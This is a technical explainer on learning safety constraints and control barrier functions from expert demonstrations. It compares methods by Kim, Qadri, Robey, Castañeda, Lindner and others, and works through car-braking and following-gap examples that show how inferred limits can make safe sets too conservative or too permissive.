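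The algorithm runs two nested loops. The inner loop keeps c fixed and uses reinforcement learning to train a policy on the reward r − λc. It raises the weight λ when the policy accumulates more of c than the expert does, and lowers λ, though never below zero, when the policy accumulates less. The resulting policy earns as much reward as it can while being about as safe as the expert by the current constraint.

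The outer loop compares all policies trained so far with the expert. It looks for the c that maximises

average of J(πⱼ, c) − J(π_E, c), minus a term that discourages erratic choices of c

where πⱼ are the trained policies and π_E is the expert's. This c penalises what the policies do and the expert does not, and the inner loop then trains a new policy under it. On the tiled floor, the first policy would walk straight over B and C, and the outer loop would respond by penalising those tiles.

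With a single task, the outer loop can forbid too many states. Kim and colleagues note that common training methods give every reachable state some probability, so the outer loop can improve its objective by forbidding every state the expert did not visit. The multi-task version uses several tasks with different rewards and one shared constraint. The inner loop trains a policy for each task with its own λ, and the outer loop chooses a single c from the combined results, considering only constraints that the experts satisfy in every task. If a second walker crosses C, it is therefore harder to attribute the first walker's detour to a constraint on C.

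Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The simulator let the robot pass through walls with a penalty, and the algorithm had to discover the walls from demonstrations of ten tasks with different starts and goals. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them by averaging or taking the maximum also failed. Training on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the walls. The demonstrations came from policies that the researchers had trained with the true constraint, so the tests don't show how human habits would affect the method.

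With a single task, the method guarantees that one of the constraints it tries will produce a policy that earns at least the expert's reward. That policy's total on the true constraint exceeds the expert's by at most an error that shrinks with further rounds. The expert doesn't need to be optimal, a weaker requirement than Chou and colleagues make. But the outer loop must search a class of functions that contains the true constraint. The guarantee also covers only expected totals, so individual runs may still fail, and if the expert sometimes violates the constraint, the guarantee allows the policy a similar amount of violation.

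Recovering the true constraint everywhere takes far more data. Kim and colleagues show that it would require as many suitably different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 for a 10×10 grid with four moves per cell. They consider this goal too strong and instead prove that, with enough training tasks drawn from the same distribution as the new tasks, the learned policies are on average nearly as safe and successful as the experts. Qadri and colleagues prove a theorem about whether the learned constraint marks failure itself or the states from which failure is unavoidable.

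### Barrier functions fitted around the data

Barrier functions start from the opposite assumption, by treating the surroundings of the recorded states as unsafe. A control barrier function h(x) is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. From every state in the set, some permitted control must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set, h may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all, so the system can't leave.

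For the car on the dry road, the stopping margin p − v²/12 can serve as h. It changes at the rate −v + vu/6, where u is the braking deceleration. Let α(h) = h, with time in seconds. At 20 m/s and 43.3 m from the wall, h is 10, and the condition −20 + 20u/6 ≥ −10 requires braking of at least 3 m/s². At the same speed, it requires the full 6 m/s² at 33.3 m and no braking at 53.3 m or more. A safety filter that enforces this condition therefore usually intervenes gradually.

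Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, fit such a function to recorded pairs of state and control. Their method requires the exact dynamics and a description of the failure set, such as a minimum distance between vehicles. It doesn't require the experts' rewards. The method first draws a small ball around each expert state, which gives a region covered by data. It then places a thin layer around this region and samples artificial "unsafe" points from the layer. Nobody has to visit these points, and many may be perfectly safe. The fitted function must satisfy three conditions:

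h ≥ γ₁ at expert states far enough from the layer

h ≤ −γ₂ at the artificial points in the layer

ḣ + α(h) ≥ γ₃ at all expert states, using the expert's own control

The margins γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ are positive because the conditions are imposed only at sampled points, while the guarantee must also hold between them. Suppose h can change by at most L per unit of distance, and every point in the layer lies within ε of a sample. If ε is less than γ₂/L, then h is negative throughout the layer. The same argument extends the other two conditions to the points between samples. Robey and colleagues prove that the learned set then lies within the region covered by data, contains no failure states and is control invariant.

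The experts' controls prove that a suitable control exists at each recorded state only if the experts demonstrate how to move away from danger. A pilot who flies level near the minimum separation provides a safe position but may not provide the control that the third condition requires. The data must also be dense. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables, much as the number of grid points does for a grid solver, but the samples have less to cover if the experts stay in a small part of the state space.

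The learned safe set can be far smaller than the true one. In a two-variable example, a state counted as geometrically safe if both variables were at or below 1. The experts moved around the origin at a radius of about 0.3, and the learned safe set was a ring between radii of about 0.23 and 0.4. It excluded the region enclosed by the ring, though that region was clearly safe.

Robey and colleagues offer a remedy for such gaps. If a system in the middle can reach failure only by crossing the ring, the middle is also safe and needs no artificial unsafe points. In a second example, with two simulated aircraft, they drew the unsafe points from states in which the aircraft were closer than 1.1 times the minimum separation. These points depend on the known failure set rather than on where the experts flew, so they should make the method less conservative.

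In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) extend the approach to systems with imperfect models and sensors. They assume a model of the dynamics and a way to estimate the state from measurements, such as camera images, each with a bound on its error. The learned set must remain invariant for every system and every state estimate within these bounds. This adds a worst-case requirement to a method based on demonstrations, and the result depends on the bounds just as a computed tube does. Each measurement must also correspond to only one state, so, for example, no two road positions can look identical to the camera. They tried the method with camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator.

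Neither method suits a system when engineers have only images of it and no model. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this case, which learns a compact description of the state from images, a model of how that state changes, and a barrier-like function that uses both. The only requirement for the demonstrations is that they contain no failures and no states from which failure is unavoidable.

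To create unsafe examples, the method first trains a model to predict the demonstrators' controls in each state. At each recorded state, it draws random controls and keeps those that the demonstrators would be unlikely to use. It simulates each one for one time step and labels the resulting state unsafe.

An unusual control can be safe. Suppose no recorded driver braked hard at 60 m from the wall. The method treats full braking there as unlikely, yet after a 0.05-second step it would leave the car 0.3 m/s slower at almost the same distance. The method could label this state unsafe, although it is safer than the one the recorded drivers reached. Castañeda and colleagues accordingly say they aim to keep the system close to the demonstrated data. They also state that the training conditions hold only at sampled points and do not guarantee that any particular set is invariant.

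The method nevertheless worked well in simulation. In one test, a car drove around a square corridor under a controller that always went straight ahead. Without a filter, the car spent 81% of the time in collision with a wall. The learned filter, trained on 450 short human drives, reduced this to 1.6%. A simpler filter that only rejected unlikely controls reached 8.8% in its strictest setting, and its corrections were about 2.7 times as large in total as the learned filter's. The learned filter probably did better because it looks ahead. A barrier function can discourage a control that is common in the data but leads towards the data's edge. Later work combines barrier functions with constraint inference (*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, 2025) and with imitation learning (*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial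 Imitation Learning from Observation*, 2026).

### Mixing demonstrated behaviour

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a safe set of policies instead of states. It describes each policy by its expected totals of several features, such as time spent speeding or time spent close behind another car, with later moments counting for less. It assumes that each hidden safety limit is linear, so a weighted sum of these totals must stay below a threshold.

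If two policies satisfy a linear limit, every mixture of them does too. The method therefore accepts any policy π whose features f(π) are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones:

f(π) = λ₁f(π₁) + … + λₖf(πₖ), with all λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₖ = 1

The policies that satisfy this condition form the convex hull of the demonstrations. Suppose one driver spends 2 seconds of each minute speeding and 6 seconds tailgating, while a second driver spends 6 seconds speeding and 2 tailgating. Any linear limits that allow both drivers also allow a driver who spends 4 seconds on each.

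Even a more careful driver, with 3 seconds each of speeding and tailgating, lies outside the hull, so the method excludes that driver's policy. It does so because it does not assume that less speeding and less tailgating are safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set would be guaranteed safe, because for every policy outside the hull, some possible limits allow all the demonstrations but forbid that policy. A third demonstration by someone who neither speeds nor tailgates would bring the careful driver inside the hull.

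The guarantee holds even if the demonstrators were poor at their tasks, as long as they were safe, but it depends heavily on the features. Suppose one driver passes an obstacle on the left, another passes it on the right, and the only feature is the average sideways position. Driving straight into the obstacle gives an average position halfway between theirs, which lies inside the hull. The linear assumption fails here because no weighted sum of that feature measures collisions. If the number of states is finite, using the time spent in each state and action as the features avoids this problem, but the list of features becomes very long.

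The limits also apply to expected totals. A mixture can follow one driver's policy on some trips and the other's on the rest, so the method can't guarantee that each trip stays within the limits.

This randomness is also why Lindner and colleagues reject ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for the problem. Under a limit on average speeding, the best policy may be to speed on only some trips, chosen at random. Without a constraint, a reward function always has a deterministic optimal policy, and that policy may break the limit. They also prove that, for two tasks with the same constraint, there may be no single penalty that makes both demonstrated policies optimal. Kim and colleagues reply that this result does not affect their algorithm, which scales the learned constraint separately for each task.

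If the demonstrators are close to optimal and their rewards vary enough, the best policy in the hull eventually performs as well as the best safe policy. The tests covered grid worlds and a driving simulation. The learned constraints led to safe driving and carried over to other tasks and environments, whereas methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often produced unsafe policies.

### What each method has to be told

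| Method | Reward or cost | Dynamics | Other inputs | Treatment of unvisited behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Required | Required | Control limits, start and goal | Marked unsafe only if a declined trajectory proves it |
| Scobee and Sastry | Required, or learned from earlier data | Required | Candidate constraints and a stopping threshold | Allowed until forbidding it improves the fit enough |
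| Kim and colleagues | Required for every task | A simulator to train in | A class of functions that contains the true constraint | Allowed unless the learned constraint penalises it |
| Robey and colleagues | Not needed | Required | Failure set | Mostly unsafe, starting at the edge of the data |
| Lindemann and colleagues | Not needed | Model with an error bound | Failure set and a bound on the error in the estimated state | Mostly unsafe, starting at the edge of the data |
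| Castañeda and colleagues | Not needed | Learned from the data | None beyond safe demonstrations | Unsafe if an unusual control leads there |
| Lindner and colleagues | Not needed | Not needed to build the set | Features in which the limits are linear | Excluded unless its features match a mixture |

Researchers disagree about whether it is reasonable to require the demonstrators' rewards. Lindner and colleagues consider this unrealistic in many applications, since drivers differ in their routes and preferences and nobody records what each one wanted. In the example of the 60 m stop at the wall, a wrong guess about the reward creates a false constraint. Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour can't generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task.

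Neither of the two walkers stepped on the bottom-left tile. If the features are the time spent on each tile, the convex hull would exclude every policy that visits that tile, even for someone whose goal is there. The integer program would leave the tile unmarked because it isn't on any shortcut that the walkers declined. An engineer who treats unmarked tiles as safe would then be relying on a tile that nobody has tested.

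## Whether constraint learning recovers the failure set or the point of no return

An expert driver whose only goal is to avoid hitting the wall is never 25 m from it at 20 m/s. A car in that state has not hit anything, but it needs 33.3 m to stop on a dry road. The expert's records contain neither this state nor any state inside the wall, so a learner trained only on these records can't distinguish these two kinds of state.

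Inverse constraint learning infers a constraint that explains why an expert passed up higher reward. Qadri and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions this constraint marks the backward reachable tube, which for the car means every state from which it can no longer stop. Researchers had commonly assumed that the constraint marks the failure set.

### Two constraints, one behaviour

The proof begins with a lemma that two versions of the expert's problem have the same solutions. In the first, the expert chooses the best policy among those that never enter the failure set. In the second, the expert chooses the best policy among those that never enter the tube.

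A policy that enters the tube eventually fails, so a policy that never fails must stay out of the tube. Conversely, the tube contains the failure set, so a policy that stays out of the tube never fails. Both problems therefore allow the same policies and have the same best policy.

The same argument applies to every set between the two. A rule against being closer to the wall than half the stopping distance would not change what a careful driver does. The demonstrations fit all of these constraints equally well, so which one is returned depends on the algorithm. The integer program of Chou and colleagues marks a cell as unsafe only if every constraint that fits the data includes it. The failure set is one of those constraints, so the marked cells lie inside it if the grid lines up. Inverse constraint learning, as Qadri and colleagues study it, tends towards the point of no return because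 it marks whatever the expert never visits.

### From the lemma to the theorem

The theorem is about an idealised version of Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm, which alternates between training policies and finding a constraint that separates them from the expert. In this version, the learner and the expert both maximise reward plus entropy, a measure of how random their choices are. The entropy term makes a policy try everything that no constraint forbids, even if only rarely.

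At the start, the algorithm has no constraint, so the first trained policy visits every state with some positive frequency, including states inside the wall. The expert solves the same problem under the true constraint. By the lemma, the expert never enters the tube, and the entropy term ensures that the expert visits every state outside it. The algorithm then looks for a function c that is high on the learner's states and low on the expert's. The best such function is

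c(s) = log( ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s) )

where ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) measure how often the learner and the expert visit state s. Inside the tube ρ_E is zero, so c is infinite. Outside it, both frequencies are positive and c is finite. The states with infinite c are therefore exactly the tube, and the algorithm finds them in a single round.

Suppose the learner spends 2% of its time in each of three small regions of the state space, around 100 m, 36 m and 25 m from the wall, all at about 20 m/s. If the expert also spends 2% of its time in the 100 m region, c is log 1 = 0 there. If the expert spends 0.1% of its time in the 36 m region, where the car can stop only by braking almost fully, c is log 20 ≈ 3. The expert is never in the 25 m region, so c is infinite there.

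Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that a single expert is unlikely to visit every safe state in practice. With several tasks, the algorithm can add up the experts' visits, so each safe state needs to be visited in only one task. The result still holds if all tasks share the same states, dynamics and constraint.

### When the premises fail

The theorem assumes an exact solver, with perfectly trained policies, exact visiting frequencies and a function c that can take any value. A real network is trained on a limited number of records and has a bounded output, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a state counts as unsafe. The car at 36 m could then be classed as safe or unsafe, because a finite cut-off can't reliably separate states that experts rarely visit from states they can't visit at all.

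If experts leave part of the safe region unvisited, the learned set is too conservative, as with the earlier drivers who were never closer than 60 m to the wall at 20 m/s. A driver who brakes later could correct this, but demonstrations can't correct it for a courtyard with walls on all sides, because an expert who starts outside can never get in, even though a car inside might be safe. An unconstrained learner can get in if the simulator lets cars pass through walls.

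If the demonstrators don't share the same dynamics, the effect is the opposite. Suppose half of the demonstrations come from cars that brake at 6 m/s² and half from trucks that brake at 4 m/s², and the state records only distance and speed. At 20 m/s, the cars need 33.3 m to stop and the trucks need 50 m. Some cars will be 40 m from the wall at that speed, so the algorithm will count that state as safe for trucks too. Mixing dry and wet roads causes the same error. The learned set is then right only for the vehicle with the best brakes on the best road, and for all others it includes states from which they can't stop in time.

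### Disturbances milder than the worst case

The lemma also depends on the claim that every trajectory from a state in the tube ends in failure. This is true by definition when there are no disturbances, but when there are, the tube contains the states from which some disturbance within the bounds could force failure, and that disturbance may never occur. Qadri and colleagues define the tube against every disturbance policy, but the expert's constraint by the expected time spent in the failure set on the expert's own trajectories. The two definitions give the same set only if the expert must allow for the worst disturbance.

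On the wet road, where the car can lose up to 2 m/s² of braking, the computed tube extends to 50 m at 20 m/s. Suppose the loss never exceeded 1 m/s² while the data was recorded. The car then needs only 40 m, and an expert who knows this can drive through the state at 45 m and still stop. The learned boundary would be at 40 m, so the inferred unsafe set would be smaller than the computed tube. It would be correct for the disturbances that occurred but 10 m too short for those the engineer wanted to guard against. An expert who always left room for a loss of 2 m/s² would teach the full 50 m, even on a dry day.

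Random disturbances complicate this. Suppose the loss is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 m/s² every tenth of a second. An expert who accepts no risk has to allow nearly the full 50 m, because 50 draws near 2 m/s² in a row are possible. But the draws tend to average out, so the car typically stops in about 40 m and needs more than 43 m less than once in a thousand attempts. An expert trained by trial and error would almost never see a crash from 43 m and might well learn to brake there.

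### The experiment

Qadri and colleagues tested their result in simulation on a variant of the Dubins car, a vehicle model whose state is its two-dimensional position and heading. The car had to drive from various starting points to various goals without touching a circular obstacle of radius 1. Its nominal speed was 0.6, and disturbances could push it by up to 0.6 along each position axis.

An agile version of the car could change its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at up to 1.5, while a sluggish version was limited to 0.7 for both. The agile car can therefore reverse at 0.9, faster than even a diagonal push of 0.85, so it can back away from an obstacle in front of it. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so if a push of 0.6 drives it towards the obstacle, it has to turn away. A quarter turn takes at least 2.2 seconds, during which the push could carry it 1.3 units. The sluggish car's tube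 is therefore clearly larger than the obstacle, while the agile car's tube nearly matches the obstacle.

The researchers trained the expert policies with full knowledge of the obstacle. They ran the multi-task algorithm for five rounds on about 200 demonstrations, each with its own start and goal. For comparison, they computed both tubes with a standard solver on a 200 × 200 × 200 grid. They report that the learned sets resemble the tubes, and attribute the errors to gaps in the demonstrations. Each task requires training a full reinforcement learning policy in every round, which limited how many tasks they could use.

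They also scored the learned sets by accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (which combines precision and recall), averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. Precision is the share of points marked unsafe that are unsafe, so it falls when the method is too conservative. Recall is the share of truly unsafe points that the method marks as unsafe, so it falls when the method is overconfident. The text presents these scores as evidence that the algorithm recovers the tube, but the caption describes them as a comparison with the true failure set.

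This hardly matters for the agile car, because the two sets nearly coincide, but it affects how to interpret the scores for the sluggish car. If the sluggish car's tube were twice the size of the failure set, an algorithm that recovered the tube perfectly would have only 50% precision against the failure set, while one that recovered the failure set perfectly would score 100% on every metric. High scores would therefore be evidence against the theorem if the caption is right and evidence for it if the text is right. The scores appear only as a bar chart, so the visual resemblance is clearer evidence, though it comes from one simple system.

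The paper also gives the bounds on the disturbances but not how they were drawn while the experts were trained and recorded. If the draws were independent and centred on zero, the disturbances would mostly have cancelled out, and the sluggish experts could have passed closer to the obstacle than the computed tube allows. The experiment therefore does not show that demonstrations recover a worst-case tube when disturbances are mild.

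Qadri and colleagues use the agile car to explain why earlier researchers missed the difference. Much of that work used agile systems, whose tubes are hard to distinguish from the failure set.

### Moving a learned constraint to another vehicle

A learned tube depends on the brakes and steering of the demonstrators' vehicle, whereas the failure set does not. Qadri and colleagues compare the failure set to a reward function and the tube to a value function, which already includes the consequences of the dynamics. The tube should speed up learning on the same vehicle, since a policy doesn't have to crash to learn which states make a crash unavoidable, but it is harder to reuse on a different vehicle.

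Suppose a truck that can brake at 4 m/s² uses a constraint learned from drivers of a car that can brake at 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, the learned boundary is 33.3 m, but the truck needs 50 m to stop. Whether this is dangerous depends on how the truck uses the constraint.

The constraint does no harm if a planner uses it to choose the truck's whole route and has a correct model of the truck. The planner rejects any route that enters the forbidden set at any time, and a truck that starts braking 45 m from the wall will enter it before stopping. The planner therefore has to start braking at least 50 m from the wall. Braking at 50 m keeps the truck out of the forbidden set. For example, when the truck has slowed to 10 m/s, it is still 12.5 m from the wall, and the car's boundary at that speed is 8.3 m.

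A safety filter that checks only the current state, by contrast, detects no violation until the truck is 33.3 m from the wall, and full braking from there still ends in a crash at 11.5 m/s. The filter fails because the safe set it checks is control invariant for the car but not for the truck. Computing the truck's tube with the learned set in place of the failure set repairs the filter and gives the correct distance of 50 m.

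Qadri and colleagues discuss only the planning case, for vehicles with three levels of agility. They conclude that a constraint learned from a fully agile vehicle, which can always avoid the failure set, transfers to less agile ones without making them overly cautious. But they expect a constraint learned from a moderately agile vehicle to make a sluggish one too cautious, because the sluggish vehicle would have to avoid a superset of its own tube.

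The paper assumes that the more agile vehicle's tube lies inside the less agile one's, which rules out any extra caution here. A truck outside its own tube can stay outside it forever, which also keeps it out of the smaller tube learned from the car. The superset therefore equals the truck's tube. Extra caution could still come from errors in the learned set, or from vehicles whose tubes are not nested, such as one with better brakes and another with better steering.

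In the opposite direction, from truck to car, both uses are conservative. The car would have to brake 50 m from the wall, although it could wait until 33.3 m. A planner might even find no permitted route, because a gap between two obstacles wide enough for a car to turn through could lie entirely inside the truck's tube.

Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set itself by learning constraints from several vehicles and keeping only the states that every constraint marks as unsafe. If the tubes are nested, the result is the tube of the most agile vehicle, so adding trucks would not change the car's 33.3 m. The method would work better with vehicles that have different strengths. It would also remove any truly unsafe state that even one of the learned constraints missed.

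They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. For the wall, the obvious feature is position without speed. Drivers stop or creep along just in front of the wall, so the records include every position short of it at some speed, and only the wall itself remains unvisited. The engineer would then recover the failure set and could compute a tube for each vehicle. But this works only if someone knows in advance that failure doesn't depend on speed.

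Earlier experiments had suggested that learned constraints transfer well. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learned constraints from a simulated four-legged robot and transferred them to a point robot and to the same four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Of the methods compared, only the paper's own produced constraints that let the new agents reach expert-level performance. The agents were trained under the constraints, which is closer to the planning case than to a filter that checks one state at a time. Disabling legs also makes the robot less capable, and a planner loses nothing when constraints transfer in that direction. The results are therefore compatible with the theorem. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) also aims at transfer. It separates the task's reward from a residual that penalises constraint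 violations, then applies the learned constraint to objects with different dynamic properties.

More recent work allows even the demonstrators' dynamics to be unknown. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only the expert's data to fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and control. The method uses this model to simulate nearby behaviour with higher reward and treats it as evidence of a constraint, so nobody has to carry out the unsafe behaviour. Errors in the model can therefore lead to errors in the constraint. If the model overestimates braking power, impossible late stops would look possible, and the algorithm would attribute the expert's avoidance of them to a constraint. The paper analyses how sensitive the recovered constraint is to such errors when its mathematical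 form is known.

### Building a safety filter on the result

If the learned set is the tube, its complement is the largest safe set, which is what a safety filter needs. Yang and Sibai (2025) build on this in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* by using the learned constraint to label states as safe or unsafe, then training a control barrier function on the labels. Their method is meant for failures that are hard to define by formula, such as tailgating.

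Their method requires the dynamics, the demonstrations and, in place of a reward, a reference controller that pursues the task without regard for safety. The algorithm simulates a policy that follows the reference controller except where this would lead into a state the current constraint forbids. It then trains the constraint network to output 1 on the states this policy visits and −1 on the expert's states. It repeats these two steps until the constraint settles. Finally, it simulates the reference controller from random starting states, labels each visited state by whether the network's output exceeds a threshold δ, and trains the barrier function with these labels.

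Yang and Sibai tested the method on four simulated systems. A point robot had to avoid a round obstacle, a Dubins car had to avoid a square one, an inverted pendulum had to stay within set limits, and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in a vertical plane had to stay off the ground. They compared it with the barrier methods of Lindemann et al. and Castañeda et al., which treat the states around the demonstrated ones as unsafe. They also trained a barrier function on the same simulated states with correct labels. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, followed by the percentage that reached the goal.

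| System | Lindemann and colleagues | Labels from the learned constraint | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Dubins car | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

With the method of Castañeda and colleagues, collisions occurred in 2.8% of pendulum runs and 65.7% of quadrotor runs. Neither of the older methods uses the reference controller, so part of the new method's advantage comes from extra information. Without that information, a method can't distinguish states the expert avoided from states the expert had no reason to visit.

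The quadrotor is the hardest test, with six state variables and only 60 demonstrations. Correct labels reduced its collision rate from 17.1% to 1.5%, so most of the collisions came from errors in the learned constraint. Some of these errors arose because the algorithm saved time by searching a grid of possible controls during training instead of retraining the barrier function in each round. Without this shortcut, collisions fell to 9.3% and successes rose to 87.6%, but training took about 25% longer.

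The effect of gaps in coverage was clearest with the point robot, which can stop instantly, so its tube is the obstacle itself. The learned constraint correctly marked the obstacle as unsafe, but it also marked regions far from it, because the demonstrations were concentrated near the obstacle. Yang and Sibai note that an expert who departs from the reference controller for reasons other than safety causes similar errors, since the algorithm attributes every departure to the constraint.

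Results were also highly sensitive to the threshold δ, which ranged from 0.3 for the pendulum to 0.6 for the point robot and the quadrotor. The researchers suggest trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. But measuring collisions requires a way to recognise failure, which may not be available for behaviour such as tailgating. Safe demonstrations alone could show that a threshold is too strict, but not too lax.

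These tests avoid the problem of mild disturbances because the simulated dynamics include no disturbances. The experts were controllers with their own barrier functions, and those functions, instead of a computed tube, also supplied the "correct" labels. For the pendulum, the experts' function is non-negative on an ellipse that covers only about 46% of the states outside the failure set. With controls of up to 5 in either direction, the range used in the training search, the pendulum could recover from nearly all the states outside the failure set. A learned set that matched the labels perfectly would therefore be conservative, because it would reproduce the experts' margin as well as the physical limit.

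## Why inferred controls can make a safe set too small or too large

Demonstrations record how people braked and steered as well as where they went, so an engineer can infer the range of controls they use and substitute it for the physical limits in the worst-case calculation. This can make the safe set larger or smaller, depending on whose limits the range replaces.

### Removing controls from one agent

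Let S(U, D) be the safe set when the ego agent chooses its controls from a range U and the other agent chooses from a range D. Suppose that the dynamics, the failure set and the time horizon stay the same. Suppose also that the ranges are fixed and uncoupled, so neither changes with the state and neither agent's choice limits the other's options. Then:

if U′ ⊆ U, then S(U′, D) ⊆ S(U, D)

if D′ ⊆ D, then S(U, D) ⊆ S(U, D′)

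Removing controls from the ego agent can only shrink its safe set, and removing controls from the other agent can only enlarge it.

The proof uses only the definition of a safe set, in the form given in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021). The other agent follows a strategy, which is a rule that chooses its control at each moment based on what the ego agent has done so far. A state is safe if, for every strategy the other agent could follow, the ego agent has some sequence of controls that avoids failure.

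For the first line, if a state is safe when the ego agent has only U′, then for each strategy the other agent might follow, some sequence from U′ avoids failure. Those sequences are still available when the ego agent has all of U, so the state is still safe. For the second line, if a state is safe when the other agent has all of D, then the ego agent can avoid failure against every strategy within D. These include every strategy that uses only D′, so the state stays safe when D shrinks to D′.

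Removing controls sometimes leaves the safe set unchanged. In the example of the car and the wall, removing all braking below 6 m/s² leaves the stopping distance at 33.3 m, because that distance depends only on the car's hardest braking. Only losing the hardest braking would change the safe set here, and everyday records rarely contain braking that hard.

Li and colleagues computed one tube for the other car's full physical range of acceleration and turning, and tubes for six driving modes that each allow a narrower range. In the slice they plot, the full-range tube is the largest, as the second line implies.

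### Gentle braking by the ego car

Suppose the demonstrators never brake harder than 3 m/s², although the car can brake at 6 m/s². The inferred stopping distance is then v²/(2·3) instead of v²/(2·6), which is twice the true distance at every speed. At 20 m/s, it is 66.7 m instead of 33.3 m. An engineer who underestimates the brakes makes the same conservative error.

Real drivers often brake more gently than this. *Simulation Study of a Traffic Light Assistant Based on Vehicle-Infrastructure Communication* (2014) gives 2 m/s² as a typical deceleration for cars approaching a red light, based on NGSIM, a public collection of vehicle paths recorded on American roads. With a limit of 2 m/s², the stopping distance would be 100 m. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) uses maximum decelerations of 4.4 m/s² for cars and 3.2 m/s² for trucks, based on highD,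 a set of recordings from German motorways. With these limits, the stopping distances would be 45.5 m for cars and 62.5 m for trucks.

None of these figures describes what the brakes can do. An engineer can usually measure that on a test track, so there is little reason to accept this conservatism for the ego car, but the limits of a stranger's car are much harder to find out.

### Gentle braking by the car ahead

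Now put the same drivers in front of the ego car. Both cars travel at 20 m/s. The ego car takes 1 second to react, during which it holds its speed, and then brakes at 6 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the paper that introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), derive the smallest safe gap for this situation. Without their allowance for a car that is still accelerating during the reaction time, it is

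gap = vρ + v²/(2b_ego) − v²/(2b_ahead), or zero if this is negative

where ρ is the reaction time, b_ego is the ego car's braking and b_ahead is the hardest braking expected from the car ahead. If the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², the gap must be 20 + 33.3 − 25 = 28.3 m.

If the engineer concludes from gentle records that the car ahead never brakes harder than 3 m/s², the formula gives 20 + 33.3 − 66.7 = −13.3 m, which means a required gap of zero. This is too small even if the conclusion is right. The formula compares where the two cars stop, and Koopman and colleagues found that it misses collisions that happen while the cars are still braking. During the ego car's reaction time, the car ahead slows to 17 m/s and the gap shrinks by 1.5 m. The ego car then brakes 3 m/s² harder than the car ahead, so it takes one more second to match speeds, and the gap shrinks by another 1.5 m. The ego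 car therefore needs a gap of 3 m.

The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Gentle demonstrations break this assumption because they lower the braking figure for the front car below the rear car's own. An engineer who replaced that figure but kept the formula would introduce a second error.

If the car ahead does brake at 8 m/s², a gap of 3 m closes in √(2·3/8) = 0.87 seconds. The ego car has not yet started to brake, and it hits the car ahead at a relative speed of 6.9 m/s. Even a car that reacted instantly would need a gap of 33.3 − 25 = 8.3 m to avoid a collision.

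The same arithmetic for other assumptions, including the 4.4 m/s² from highD, gives the following results.

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Gap at 20 m/s | Result if it brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 3.0 m | Impact at 6.9 m/s after 0.87 s |
| 4.4 m/s² | 8.3 m | Impact at 9.0 m/s after 1.5 s |
| 6 m/s² | 20.0 m | Impact at 10.0 m/s after 2.7 s |
| 8 m/s² | 28.3 m | The ego car just stops in time |

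If the gap is still too small to prevent a crash, increasing it can make the impact more severe, because the car ahead has more time to slow down first. A larger gap also makes crashes rarer. With a gap of 20 m, the ego car crashes only if the car ahead brakes harder than 6 m/s².

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the car ahead brakes harder than assumed, and that its true braking limit cannot be determined from the rear car. The safest assumption is that the car ahead could stop instantly, but this requires a gap of 53.3 m at 20 m/s, which they say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the assumed braking limit.

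Calibrating to driving data still leaves the braking limit for the car ahead uncertain. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* tests two versions of RSS calibrated to naturalistic driving, with limits of 4.585 and 8.086 m/s² for that car. For the ego car above, the first would require a gap of 9.7 m and the second 28.6 m. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts the movements of other road users, estimates their braking limits from their own recent paths, partly to reduce excessive caution. A planner that used such estimates to set its gap would follow most closely behind drivers who had not yet needed to brake hard.

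### Restricting both agents at once

An engineer who believes that 3 m/s² is the limit of normal braking might apply it to both cars. The two stopping distances then cancel and leave only the reaction distance, which is 20 m at 20 m/s. If the true limits are 6 m/s² for the ego car and 8 m/s² for the car ahead, the gap should be v + v²/48 metres (with v in m/s), so the rule is too short at every speed, by 8.3 m at 20 m/s. Underestimating the ego car's braking makes the gap too long and underestimating the other car's makes it too short, but here the second error is larger. If the ego car could brake at 10 m/s², it would need only 15 m at 20 m/s, and the same rule would be conservative.

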